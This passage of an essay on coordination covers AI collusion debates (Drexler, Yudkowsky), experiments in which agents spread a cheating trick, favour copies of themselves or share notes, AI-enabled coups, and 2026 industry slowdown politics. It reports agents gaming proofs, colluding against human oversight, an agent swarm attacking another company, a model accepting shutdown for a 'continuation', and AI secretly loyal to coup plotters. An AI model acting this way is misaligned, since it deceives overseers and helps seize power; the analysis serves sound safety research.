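The result bears on an older dispute about whether many powerful AI systems would amount to one opponent. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argued that people could get trustworthy answers from systems that perform tasks far better than any human, without trusting any of them. People would have the systems propose plans and look for faults in one another's work. The usual objection is that the systems would collude to deceive the humans.

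Drexler replied that collusion depends on circumstances that designers can choose. His essay *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* repeats his list of six conditions that make it easier. The DeepMind experiment met most of them:

| Condition that helps collusion | In the DeepMind experiment |
|---|---|
| Few participants | No, there were 100 |
| Success even if some refuse to join | Yes, a fake proof counted whoever objected |
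| Similar participants | Yes, they had one model and the same core instructions |
| Free communication | Yes |
| Repeated decisions that others can observe | Yes, through the library |
| Common knowledge of these circumstances | Doubtful, since most agents never noticed the cheating |

Drexler would reverse these conditions by using many different systems with conflicting objectives, limiting what they can tell each other, and giving them no memory of earlier decisions. Above all, he would design the setup so that a single honest critic could make a deception fail.

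Suppose a deception fails if any one of $n$ critics reports it, and each critic independently stays silent with probability $q$. The deception then survives with probability $q^n$. If $q = 0.9$, it survives twenty critics about 12% of the time and fifty about 0.5% of the time. But if the critics are copies that always make the same choice, it survives 90% of the time, however many there are. Drexler accepts that designers must sometimes treat several copies as a single source of information.

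His argument is strongest as a claim that engineers can build some collections of AI systems that are both useful and unable to collude. He does not need to show that every collection would be safe.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who expects superintelligent systems to be catastrophic by default, thinks such arrangements would fail when they mattered most. If twenty systems are much smarter than their designers and would all do better by cooperating than by betraying each other, he considers it hubris to think the designers can make them choose betrayal.

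AI systems don't need to share a goal to cooperate. Two systems with different aims might both prefer dividing the world's resources between them to letting humans switch them off. Only systems with almost exactly opposite goals would have nothing to gain from a deal. Each system could predict how the others reason and cooperate with those that seemed likely enough to cooperate in return. Humans would be left out because they can't predict the systems nearly as well. The idea resembles program equilibrium, except that the systems don't have to be identical.

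The two disagree less about weaker systems. Yudkowsky grants that engineers might keep weaker systems from cooperating, but doubts that such systems could accomplish anything decisive before someone builds stronger ones. Drexler thinks they could, for instance by helping people design and build strong defences in time. Much of their dispute is therefore about whether a system can be useful enough to matter and still limited enough to control.

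### What present models can settle

The DeepMind experiment does not refute Yudkowsky, because it did not meet his main premise. The agents couldn't all gain by cooperating with the cheats, since any problem one agent claimed was lost to the others. The agents were also far less capable than the systems he has in mind. According to Anthropic, current agents work well together when they can treat each other as tools with defined inputs and outputs, but have trouble when they have to deal with each other as long-lived peers with their own goals.

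It supports Drexler in one respect, because critics appeared even among copies that could communicate freely. It also shows why he wants a single critic to be able to stop a deception, since the 24 critics here stopped nothing.

Current models are more useful for testing Drexler's conditions one at a time. Researchers could repeat the experiment with a monitored complaints channel, several different models, or a reward that all the agents share. They could also repeat it on each new generation of models. If opposition steadily disappeared as the models became more capable, even when one objection was enough to block the cheating, Yudkowsky's prediction would seem considerably more likely.

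### Whether an agent treats a copy as itself

*Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (Perrault and Wilder, 2026) examines why an agent cooperates with a copy of itself. The agent might care how the copy fares, or it might help only because they share the same goals. These motives can look the same until the copy's interests conflict with the agent's own. An agent that cares about the copy should then keep helping, while one that helped only because of shared goals should stop.

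Perrault and Wilder told models that they lived in a simulated economy where each instance paid 10 credits per round for its computing power and shut down if its balance fell below zero. Each model chose between packages that set the work and pay for itself and another instance. The researchers varied how they described the other instance and whether future partners would learn of the choice.

GPT-5.6 Sol valued a credit for the other instance as highly as one for itself when that instance was described as a "continuation", a "fork" or a model with similar goals. The continuation and the fork were both exact duplicates of the agent's context up to that moment, and their descriptions differed only in that word. Sol was often willing to let itself be shut down so that a continuation could receive 10,000 extra credits, but almost never for a fork. Perrault and Wilder take this as a sign of concern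 for instances that seem close to the agent, because the change of word did not alter what it could gain by cooperating. Sol was also more generous with credits when its choices were public, which suggests a concern for reputation.

Claude Fable 5.1, by contrast, gave other instances' credits the same weight as its own, almost regardless of who those instances were, and publicity made little difference. It was less protective of an instance that spent its spare credits on video games.

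One version of the experiment comes close to the reasoning that Yudkowsky expects. The researchers told the models that they would repeat the test many times and score each model by its average credits, so that a model would benefit from cooperating with copies whose choices it could predict. Fable began to favour copies of itself over other instances, but Sol and a third model, GLM 5.3, became more selfish. The reasoning therefore appeared in one of the three models, and only after the researchers had explained the scoring.

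Perrault and Wilder warn against reading much into these results, because the setting was obviously artificial and small changes in framing can alter the models' behaviour dramatically. They expect future models to have more stable attitudes, and present the study mainly as a way to measure those attitudes. For now, changing one word in an agent's instructions, from "continuation" to "fork", can change whom it will make sacrifices for, which is a reason not to classify agents by model alone.

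### Coordination without knowing of a partner

Agents can also combine their work without knowing that other agents exist. Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, gave four agents short arithmetic tasks, two of which were halves of the same calculation. In one run, one agent had to add the digits of 861298 (34) and another had to add the digits of 659838 (39). Both had to report the product, 1,326, but neither had the other's number.

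The four agents in each run were copies of one model. Each agent could save notes in a small store that its instructions described as part of its own workspace, but all four shared the same store. The instructions never mentioned other agents, but told each agent to check its workspace again before submitting an answer.

| Model | Runs in which an agent read another's note | Runs in which both halves of the pair got the right answer |
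|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 50 of 50 | 48 of 50 |
| GPT-5.4 | 50 of 50 | 34 of 50 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40 of 40 | 30 of 40 |
| GPT-5 nano | 45 of 49 | 15 of 49 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 26 of 49 | 12 of 49 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6 of 96 | 1 of 96 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 |

The headcount, the tasks and the store were the same throughout, so the differences came mainly from the models. More expensive models did not reliably coordinate more than cheaper ones from the same company. The models differed mainly in whether their agents wrote down their halves of the calculation at all. Across two versions of the experiment, there were 501 runs in which an agent could see that the store contained another agent's note, and in 493 of them at least one agent read such a note. When the researchers put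 the missing halves in the store themselves, even Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash found and used them almost every time.

A second researcher in the group rebuilt the experiment from a written protocol and reproduced most of the results. GPT-5.4 mini coordinated less often in the new version, and GPT-5.4 produced too many malformed replies to compare. Coordination was also lower when the second researcher wrote the instructions, though some of the models' settings had changed too.

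Two further tests show that the agents needed little intent to coordinate. When each agent had a private store, GPT-6 Astra's joint successes fell from 49 out of 50 to none, but its agents still wrote notes in every run, apparently for themselves. Removing the sentence about rechecking the workspace reduced the number of runs in which an Astra agent read another's note from 50 to 1. A developer could easily include such a sentence to make agents more careful, without realising that it would also lead them to read each other's notes.

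The zero for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview is surprising because agents on Gemini 3.1 Pro spread a complicated trick in under half an hour in the DeepMind experiment. The most likely explanation is that the DeepMind system automatically saved every accepted proof to the library. In the arithmetic experiment, the agents had to write the notes themselves, and those on this model did so in only one run out of 50. A test of the model alone would not have shown how quickly its agents could spread a trick on a platform that saved their work for them.

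Neither experiment mixed different models. Abrahamsson and colleagues cite a study by Hayler and colleagues in which advanced agents playing simple games coordinated well with copies of their own model but poorly with other models. A shared model is therefore still a useful warning sign of a bloc, though it is neither necessary nor sufficient for one.

### Groups that change within an hour

At noon, an analyst would have classified the 100 DeepMind agents as a single group of collaborators. By 12:43, some were cheating, others were organising against the cheats, and most were still working as before. The five converts had changed sides by then. No agents had joined, and the model and the channels had not changed.

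Competition law can treat 32 football teams as one actor for scheduling and as 32 actors for selling caps, and those arrangements last for years. Groups of AI agents can change much faster, so identifying a bloc may require specifying a time as well as a purpose. It would probably be more practical to record what allows groups to form, such as the shared model, the communication channels and the scoring rule, and then monitor the channels while the agents run.

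*The Next Web* argues that closing the channels would have removed the audit without preventing the cheating. This seems only half right. Prover-theta would still have found the trick, but the others learned it mostly from the library and would otherwise have had to discover it separately. Cutting off the library would probably have slowed the cheating a great deal, but it would also have hidden the remaining cheating from the agents that objected to it.

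Paglieri and colleagues prefer to give agents open channels, because they expect agents without them to create secret ones. The Indian Express quotes their recommendation of "attractive, structured, auditable, and monitored communication channels". Abrahamsson and colleagues would separate agents' storage unless sharing is intended, and record who wrote what. The two policies are compatible, since a developer can close accidental channels and supervise the deliberate ones.

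Paglieri and colleagues also want agents to have a say in the rules and to be able to impose penalties that grow with repeated offences. They take this from Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who studied how communities manage shared resources such as fisheries. The whistleblowers had compatible goals, shared information and a channel, but no way to enforce a rule. The power to enforce rules would make it easier to stop a cheat, but any group of agents could also use that power to silence an objector.

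## Seizing power with fewer people

A coup is an illegal seizure of government by people inside the state, often army officers. Its leaders can rarely succeed alone, because they need soldiers to obey, officials to keep working and other commanders not to intervene. Any of these people might object, as some of the DeepMind agents did. Coups therefore raise a question about humans that earlier cases raised mostly about software and companies: how much depends on the number of people involved, and how much on whether they act together.

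### Backing the likely winner

*Seizing Power* (2014), by the political scientist Naunihal Singh, examines why some coups succeed and others fail. Singh collected 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000, of which 238 succeeded. He also spent a year in Ghana, where he interviewed people for hundreds of hours. *Power Lies Trembling* reports that Ghana had ten coup attempts between 1966 and 1983.

Singh considers a coup a coordination game, a situation in which "each individual has an incentive to do what others are doing", as Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* quotes him. He rejects the idea that it is like a battle, which the stronger side wins, or an election, which the more popular side wins. In Democracy Paradox's *Naunihal Singh on the Myth of the Coup Contagion* (2022), he describes officers who backed the side that was starting to win although they preferred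 the other. They didn't want to be on the losing side, and they were afraid of dragging the country into a civil war.

A simple version of the game shows how far such an officer might go. Suppose he values being on the winning side at $w$ and staying loyal to the government at $v$, and thinks the coup will succeed with probability $p$. Joining is worth $pw$ to him, and staying loyal is worth $(1-p)w + v$. He joins if

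$$p > \frac{1}{2} + \frac{v}{2w}.$$

An officer with no preference between the sides joins a coup once he thinks it is more likely than not to succeed. If loyalty matters 40% as much to him as being on the winning side, he joins only when he thinks the chance of success is above 70%. If loyalty matters at least as much as being on the winning side, he never joins.

The same army can therefore either defend the government or join the coup, depending on what its officers expect. If they all expect the others to defend the government, they defend it too, even if most of them dislike it. They join the coup if they all expect it to succeed, even if most of them would rather it failed. The army can switch sides without any officer's preferences changing.

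Filan (2025), in *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, asked how a third of an army could defeat the other two thirds. Davidson, a researcher at the Forethought institute, answered that it couldn't if the majority all knew they were on the same side. But even a tenth might win if each of the other soldiers believed that everyone else had accepted the new leader, because meeting to find out otherwise would be dangerous. The majority has compatible goals and far more soldiers, but it lacks shared information and a safe channel, two of the four parts of coordination capacity.

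The plotters of the August 1991 Soviet coup had the stronger forces but lost. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* notes that all the high-level officers supported the coup. But Orbach's *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (2017) reports that Boris Yeltsin's side persuaded the public and the army that the plotters were isolated and losing troops. The plotters came to doubt that their soldiers would obey, and cancelled the attack on parliament at the last moment.

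### Success by rank

Singh found that the higher the rank of a coup's leaders, the more likely the coup is to succeed. This fits his theory because majors and colonels command the fighting units, whereas generals have the connections and authority to convince others that a coup has already succeeded.

*Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy* (Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz, 2021) found a similar pattern in 477 coup attempts between 1950 and 2017. It separated "elite officers", who were political insiders, from "combat officers", who were not. The number of successes in each group can be calculated from the percentages it reports.

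| Leaders of the coup | Attempts | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite officers | 191 | 146 | 76.4% |
| Combat officers | 286 | 83 | 29.0% |

These categories overlap with rank but are not the same. Another dataset lists a general among the plotters in 49 of the combat officers' coups and no general in 40 of the elite officers' coups. Colonel Nasser's 1952 coup in Egypt counts as a combat officer's coup, but his 1954 coup counts as an elite officer's because by then he belonged to the ruling junta. Albrecht and colleagues take the gap in success rates as a sign that insiders coordinate better.

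Sutton (2016), in *Seizing Power*, a review of Singh's book, points out that officers of higher rank may simply control more force. Capozza (2026), in *When Coups Win*, offers a different explanation, that success rates mainly reflect when plotters choose to act. Suppose a successful coup would gain its leader $G$ and a failed one would cost him $L$. The attempt is worthwhile if

$$p > \frac{L}{G+L}.$$

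A general who would lose three times as much as he would gain should wait until his chance of success is 75%. A captain who would gain two and a half times as much as he would lose should act at about 29%. If plotters moved as soon as the odds were good enough, this difference in attitude to risk would almost reproduce the figures in the table, even if the general and the captain were equally good at coordinating.

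Coup success rates by rank are therefore weaker evidence for Singh's theory than they first appear, but that doesn't support headcount as the explanation. Capozza also treats a coup as a coordination problem among elites, in which a plotter's influence comes from arms, command and closeness to power, and extra people add nothing by themselves.

### When enough people refuse

Orbach thinks Singh's theory is wrong to leave little room for political beliefs. Seven of the eight coups that Singh studied in depth took place in Ghana, and Orbach's own cases from Germany and Japan look different. In July 1944, the German officers who tried to kill Hitler told their colleagues that the whole army had joined them. Some colleagues believed this while Hitler's fate was uncertain, but the plot collapsed once they learned he was alive, since both sides assumed that soldiers would not act against him. In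 Japan in 1936, some senior officers sympathised with a revolt by their juniors until the emperor ordered them to crush it.

The formula for the officer's choice covers both cases. Devotion to a leader raises $v$, and if everyone knows about it, it also lowers $p$, because each officer expects the others to stay loyal. Beliefs can therefore determine whether a coup succeeds even if officers mainly want to be on the winning side.

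The failed 2016 coup in Turkey shows how refusal can spread. The rebels captured a major television station, but President Erdogan spoke to the nation through an aide's phone. Crowds surrounded the tanks, and all the major opposition parties denounced the coup. Not all of these people supported Erdogan, but each could see that many others opposed the rebels.

Public protest can also help plotters. *Popular Protest and Elite Coordination in a Coup d'etat* (Casper and Tyson, 2014) models protests as a signal that all members of the elite can see. A protest that reveals how unpopular the leader is makes it easier for them to move against him together. Whether coordination among citizens protects a government therefore depends on what the citizens want and who else sees them act.

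Even after a successful coup, the new rulers need people to cooperate with them. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that eventually handed power back because so much of society was unwilling to work with it. He thinks sufficiently powerful AI would weaken this check by replacing the people who refuse.

### Replacing the people who could refuse

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, develops this concern. Seizing a country has always required many people to cooperate, and any of them could refuse, stall or warn someone. If AI systems could do their work, a small group would no longer need their cooperation.

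The report covers coups by soldiers, heads of state and companies. Davidson told Filan that mature democracies have been fairly safe from military coups but less so from "executive coups", in which an elected leader gradually removes the checks on his power. He gave Venezuela as the clearest example. Such leaders have usually needed an ideology or a plausible excuse to keep their supporters, which has limited how openly they could act.

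Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar are concerned about three features of AI in particular:

- AI systems might be loyal to one person, where human staff would also have a conscience, a profession and the law to consider.
- This loyalty might be secret, so that other people rely on the systems without knowing whom they serve.
- One group might have exclusive access to the most capable systems, which would give it a large advantage over courts, legislatures and rivals in planning and strategy.

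The armed forces are their most extreme example. American soldiers are strongly opposed to breaking the law and expect their colleagues to be as well. Davidson says that if military robots could fully replace them, current law might allow the robots to follow any order from the head of state. This would require machines far more capable than today's, and his argument depends on someone deploying robots that are loyal to the head of state in this way.

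Loyal systems might not have to be in the majority. When Filan suggested that a varied population of AI systems would be harder to use for a coup, Davidson replied that 10% could be enough if they were secretly loyal to the plotters and the other 90% did nothing in a constitutional crisis. Variety among systems is therefore a poor safeguard if most of them do nothing when they are confused. But systems that intervened in politics on their own judgement would be alarming too, especially if their judgement was wrong.

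One objection is that the plotters could lose control of the AI they use in place of people. A commenter on the LessWrong forum's version of the report *AI-enabled coups* argues that anyone who attempts such a coup has to trust the AI and can't easily use humans to keep it under control. A misaligned system, with goals its operators did not intend, could then take power for itself. The July incident at OpenAI, in which hundreds of agents worked together in ways the company did not want, is a reason to take this objection seriously. But the objection offers limited reassurance that a coup would fail, because the government might still fall to the AI instead of the plotters.

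### The arithmetic of refusal

Suppose a plan needs $n$ people and fails if even one of them refuses. If each refuses independently with a probability of 5%, the chance that at least one does is

$$1-(1-0.05)^n.$$

If each person has an independent 5% chance of refusing to help seize power, the chance that at least one refuses is 99.4% for 100 people and 22.6% for five. Replacing 95 of the 100 with obedient machines would remove most of this protection, even if the remaining five were as principled as before. But if the people all refuse or all comply together, the chance of a refusal is 5% for either group.

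Real groups are usually somewhere in between. If the 100 people are soldiers in five units, and each unit always follows its colonel, there are only five independent decisions, so the chance of a refusal is again 22.6%. The effective number of independent judgments matters in much the same way when people ask many AI agents for an estimate.

But one refusal often isn't enough to stop a coup. Suppose each of the 100 people has a 5% chance of refusing and the plotters need any 90 of them, so the plan fails only if at least 11 refuse. If people decide independently, the chance of failure is about 1.1%. If everyone decides alike, it is 5%, so independence here makes the plan more likely to succeed.

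The refusers do much better if they can influence the others. Suppose each person first decides independently, but if even one refuses, everyone else finds out and is persuaded to refuse too.

| What the plan needs | Independent decisions | All decide alike | Everyone follows the first refuser |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 5 people | 22.6% | 5% | 22.6% |
| All 100 people | 99.4% | 5% | 99.4% |
| Any 90 of 100 people | 1.1% | 5% | 99.4% |

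The percentages are the chances that refusal stops the plan. The last column is far too optimistic for most real coups, since plotters can arrest the first person who objects or keep others from hearing about it. But it shows why a large number of people can be a weak safeguard if they are isolated from each other, and a strong one if they can make their own judgements and act on them together. The refusers in Turkey could see one another, unlike those in Davidson's example of the silent majority.

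The same arithmetic applies when AI systems take over the work. A hundred copies of one model might all respond to an unlawful order in the same way. They would then need to refuse 99.4% of the time to offer as much protection as 100 independent people who each refuse 5% of the time. A developer might be able to train a model to be that reliable, which would be an improvement on a human staff whose members all decide the same way. The protection would then depend heavily on whoever trained the model and whoever could change it.

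Copies don't always make the same decision, as the DeepMind experiment showed, but their disagreements may not prevent a seizure of power. An operator can give a refused request to another copy, whereas a plotter who asks one official after another risks exposure each time. If each copy independently refused 95% of the time, there would still be a 64% chance that at least one of 20 would comply. A refusal is more useful if someone who can act on it learns of it, but none of the agents in the July incident alerted a human.

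### Whose coordination?

These results qualify the argument that coordination matters more than headcount. The number of people a plan needs can be an important safeguard, provided that their decisions are at least partly independent. Coordination can help plotters seize power, but it can also help other people stop them. A single score for a country's coordination capacity would hide this difference, and could make a population that is good at resisting coups look like a risk.

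A taxonomy that classifies groups only as single actors can also miss changes inside them. Suppose the ministry that ARCHES can count as one human replaces nearly all of its forty thousand staff with AI systems that obey the minister. The ministry would still count as one actor, and might even behave more like one than before, but tens of thousands of people who could have refused an illegal order would be gone.

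A classification of this kind of risk would have to identify the people trying to take power, those whose cooperation they need, and those who could resist from outside. It should record how well each group can coordinate, because a new secure channel for soldiers could help them organise a coup or discover that most of their colleagues oppose one. It should also record how many people the plotters need cooperation from and how independently those people decide whether to give it.

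## When separate groups cannot coordinate

In the coup cases, many people opposed the plotters but could not act because they didn't know what the others would do. AI developers had a similar problem in 2026. Several of their leaders said the industry should slow down, but by early December they had announced no common limit on its pace. Managers at each company can stop its training runs, but the companies found it much harder to coordinate with each other.

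### From a letter to a delay

In late July, more than 1,200 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other leading AI companies signed a short letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". They acknowledged that no company could realistically slow down alone, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). They stated that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to set the pace of the whole field (Fortune, 2026), and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop these tools. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi points out that they wanted a way to slow down later and did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

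Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, went further on 12 September. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues for slowing down because AI systems had begun to speed up the development of their successors and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. He proposed three steps.

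1. Each developer gives outside evaluators the same access as employees, so that they can verify what it is doing.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Governments would have to help, because some of these agreements would be legally difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step on its own. OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman promised to do the same, and Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also supported the essay, according to Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes*. But Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed a model on its own over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety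 Concerns* (2026).

President Trump rejected an AI slowdown. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that he sees AI as a contest with China and wants minimal regulation. On 29 September, he and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is Trump's preferred name for AI. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. None of these measures would by itself slow AI development.

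The US and China also agreed in September to hold talks on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese government called them the "AI Dialogue", according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the two countries planned to share methods for testing models before release, as UA.News' *Treasury Secretary Bessent announces US-China dialogue on AI* reports. After Trump and Xi Jinping met in China that month, Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made using AI. But no written statement included this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and Trump still opposed "any form of globalist regulation".

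On 30 November, Anthropic and OpenAI each published a proposal. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Amodei outlined a law to slow development. Anthropic had also delayed its next model's pretraining, the longest and most expensive stage of training, by at least six weeks. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed limits on how capable superintelligent systems may become relative to people. OpenAI would let these limits rise as safeguards improve.

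Neither proposal had much political support in early December. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a "chilly reception" for Amodei's ideas outside Anthropic. Democrats had won both houses of Congress in November, but *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) found it unclear what they would do about AI. Some members wanted more than a slowdown. Representative Greg Casar called for a permanent ban on AI "too powerful for humans to control", according to *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (Common Dreams, 2026).

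### Why a shared wish may not be enough

Suppose two developers each choose whether to slow down or race. In each cell of the tables below, the first number is the payoff to the developer choosing the row, and the second is its rival's. The numbers are only illustrative. The first table shows an assurance game.

| | Rival slows | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Race | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

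Both developers do best if both slow, and neither would then gain by racing. But a developer that expects its rival to race should race too, because 2 is better than 0. If the rival will slow with probability $p$, slowing is worth $4p$ and racing is worth $3p + 2(1-p)$. The developer should therefore slow if

$$p > \frac{2}{3}.$$

Trust is enough in this game, although it takes quite a lot. The officers in Singh's account of coups face a similar choice.

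More rivals make trust harder. Suppose a single racing company is enough to spoil the slowdown, and a developer thinks each rival has an independent 90% chance of slowing. With three rivals, the chance that all of them slow is 73%, so the developer should slow as well. With four, the chance is 66%, just below the threshold. So headcount matters here too, unless something makes the rivals decide together, as an enforced law would.

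The second table shows a prisoner's dilemma, in which trust doesn't solve the problem.

| | Rival slows | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Race | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each developer now does better by racing, because it gets 5 instead of 3 if the other slows and 1 instead of 0 if the other races. So both race and get 1 each, although both would prefer to slow together and get 3. A developer that is certain its rival will slow has even more to gain by racing.

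A penalty of more than 2 for racing would make slowing the better choice in every case. If inspectors catch only half the violations, the penalty has to be more than 4.

Repeated dealings can also help. Suppose the developers face the same choice many times, and each slows until the other races, after which it always races. If $\delta$ is the probability that there will be another round, a developer has no reason to break the agreement if

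$$\frac{3}{1-\delta} \geq 5 + \frac{\delta}{1-\delta},$$

which means that $\delta$ must be at least 50%. If a cheat can race for two rounds before its rival responds, $\delta$ must be at least 71%. This may be a poor safeguard for AI development. A developer might think that its next model will give it a lead nobody can ever close, in which case its rivals would have no later round in which to punish it.

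### Which game the developers face

Axios calls the developers' situation a "classic prisoner's dilemma", on the grounds that slowing together may be safer but any company that slows alone risks defeat. This description fits both tables, because slowing alone is worth 0 in each. But a developer that knew its rivals were slowing would join them in the assurance game and race ahead in the prisoner's dilemma.

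The executives' statements of support can't settle this, because in both games a developer that intends to race still does better if its rival slows. It therefore has a reason to speak in favour of a slowdown. The game theorist Robert Aumann made this point in 1990 about games like the first one.

Actions that require a sacrifice are better evidence. Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Six weeks is about half of a three-month lead. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic also moved dozens of engineers from capabilities work to safety and security. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, at what it called a "real competitive cost", according to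 NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

In both tables, a developer that expected its rivals to race would race too. The two companies may therefore have had less to lose by slowing alone than the tables suggest. Amodei argues that a responsible company attracts better recruits, which leads its competitors to copy it. But the tables include only two choices, and these companies chose something in between. Anthropic, for instance, continued its smaller-scale research during the delay. A company may also accept a delay of six weeks but not one of a year.

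OpenAI also complained that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards. If OpenAI was sincere about what held it back, the complaint suggests an assurance game, because in a one-off prisoner's dilemma a developer would race regardless of what it knew about its rivals.

The commercial rewards suggest a prisoner's dilemma. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion by selling shares to the public in November, according to UA.News, and a company with such investors could gain a great deal by pulling ahead. Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, Freedom Bunker reports, although Hassabis had supported Amodei's essay. These releases are weak evidence of a prisoner's dilemma, because a company that didn't trust its rivals might also keep releasing models in an assurance game.

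Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* concludes that scientific rivals may restrain themselves but commercial rivals rarely do. It contrasts the 1975 Asilomar conference, where scientists helped keep research on new DNA techniques from getting ahead of knowledge of the risks, with the case of the 737 Max, whose limitations Boeing hid while under pressure to catch up with Airbus.

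The payoffs can also change. Amodei thought a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. He now thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, which raises the value of slowing together. Fear of a race also makes slowing together easier in an assurance game. If the payoff when both race fell from 2 to 1, a developer would need to be only 50% confident that its rival would slow, instead of 67%. In the prisoner's dilemma, fear doesn't change the choice until racing together becomes worse than slowing alone, and even then each developer would prefer to race while the other slows.

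Governments may see the payoffs differently from companies. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reports that Trump said "whoever wins AI wins". Someone who believes this will put a very high value on racing while others slow. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, disputes that removing safeguards makes a country more secure. If he is right, some governments may be closer to an assurance game than they think, and better evidence about the risks could achieve part of what a treaty would.

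Anthropic's and OpenAI's November proposals suit different games. OpenAI would publish its progress on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, which could show rivals how fast it was moving. That might build enough trust for an assurance game, although OpenAI's chief scientist acknowledged that companies calculate perplexity differently, according to UA.News. OpenAI's proposal does not explain what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Anthropic's Amodei wants a law because he doesn't expect voluntary measures to bind everyone. An enforced law could work in either game, so it is the safer choice for anyone unsure which one applies, provided it does not create a worse problem.

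### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

The two games show that groups can fail to cooperate for different reasons. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) uses such differences to classify AI risks into three ways that interactions among AI agents can go wrong. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal fail to cooperate. In conflict, agents with different goals fail to cooperate. In collusion, agents cooperate when people do not want them to.

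| Type of failure | Example with two parties |
|---|---|
| Miscoordination | A chatbot and a booking agent buy a traveller a ticket from the wrong city. |
| Conflict | Two developers race although both would prefer to slow together. |
| Collusion | Two pricing agents keep prices high at their customers' expense. |

All three examples involve two parties, so headcount does not distinguish them. The roughly 1,200 agents on the message board in July belong in the same category as the two pricing agents. The categories also help in choosing a remedy. The booking agents need a better way to share information, the developers need a reason to keep an agreement, and the pricing agents may need to see less of each other's behaviour.

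The second example applies the classification to developers, although Hammond and colleagues designed it for AI agents. It also assumes that the developers are in a prisoner's dilemma. If they were instead in an assurance game, the example would fall between miscoordination and conflict, because both sides would prefer the same outcome but a developer that raced would still do better than a rival it left behind.

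Hammond and colleagues also list seven factors that can contribute to these failures. Two of them, information asymmetries and commitment problems, roughly match what the developers lack in the two games.

Anyone who uses the classification has to decide who the agents are before describing what goes wrong between them, so sorting by interaction complements sorting by bloc. OpenAI and Anthropic are two agents if the question is whether their managers will agree to slow down. The employees who signed the July letter are a different group, spread across several companies. They had a common aim and a way to express it together, but they could not make their employers follow a plan.

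### High and low capacity can both be dangerous

In July, OpenAI's agents coordinated well enough to attack another company, while OpenAI and its competitors could not agree to slow down. Critch and Krueger described how both too much and too little coordination among machines can cause problems, and the developers show that this also applies to human institutions.

| | Inside one group | Between groups |
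|---|---|---|
| Danger from high capacity | A swarm carries out an attack that its operator did not want. | Rival companies agree to keep prices high. |
| Danger from low capacity | A government makes a promise that its own legislature will not keep. | Developers continue a race that all of them would like to slow. |

Greater coordination capacity can therefore raise or lower risk. A regulator that treated every increase as a warning would discourage the trust developers need to slow down, while one that treated every increase as progress would have counted the message board as progress too.

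When groups cannot coordinate with each other, better coordination inside each group can also increase the danger. If AI agents become better at doing research together, each developer can advance faster, and its rivals have less time to notice and respond. This would make the prisoner's dilemma harder to escape, because a developer that cheated could gain more before anyone reacted.

Anyone classifying a group therefore has to record how it would probably use its coordination and who would be affected. Hammond and colleagues partly do this by defining collusion as unwanted cooperation, but people may disagree about what is unwanted. For example, Amodei considers an agreement among developers a safety measure, while some of his critics consider it a cartel.

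### An agreement could concentrate power

The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that pacing would mainly benefit large companies such as Anthropic, because new competitors could not afford to comply. It also questions the evaluators' independence, reporting that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to evaluate it. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) also objects to letting the industry police itself, and notes that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow.

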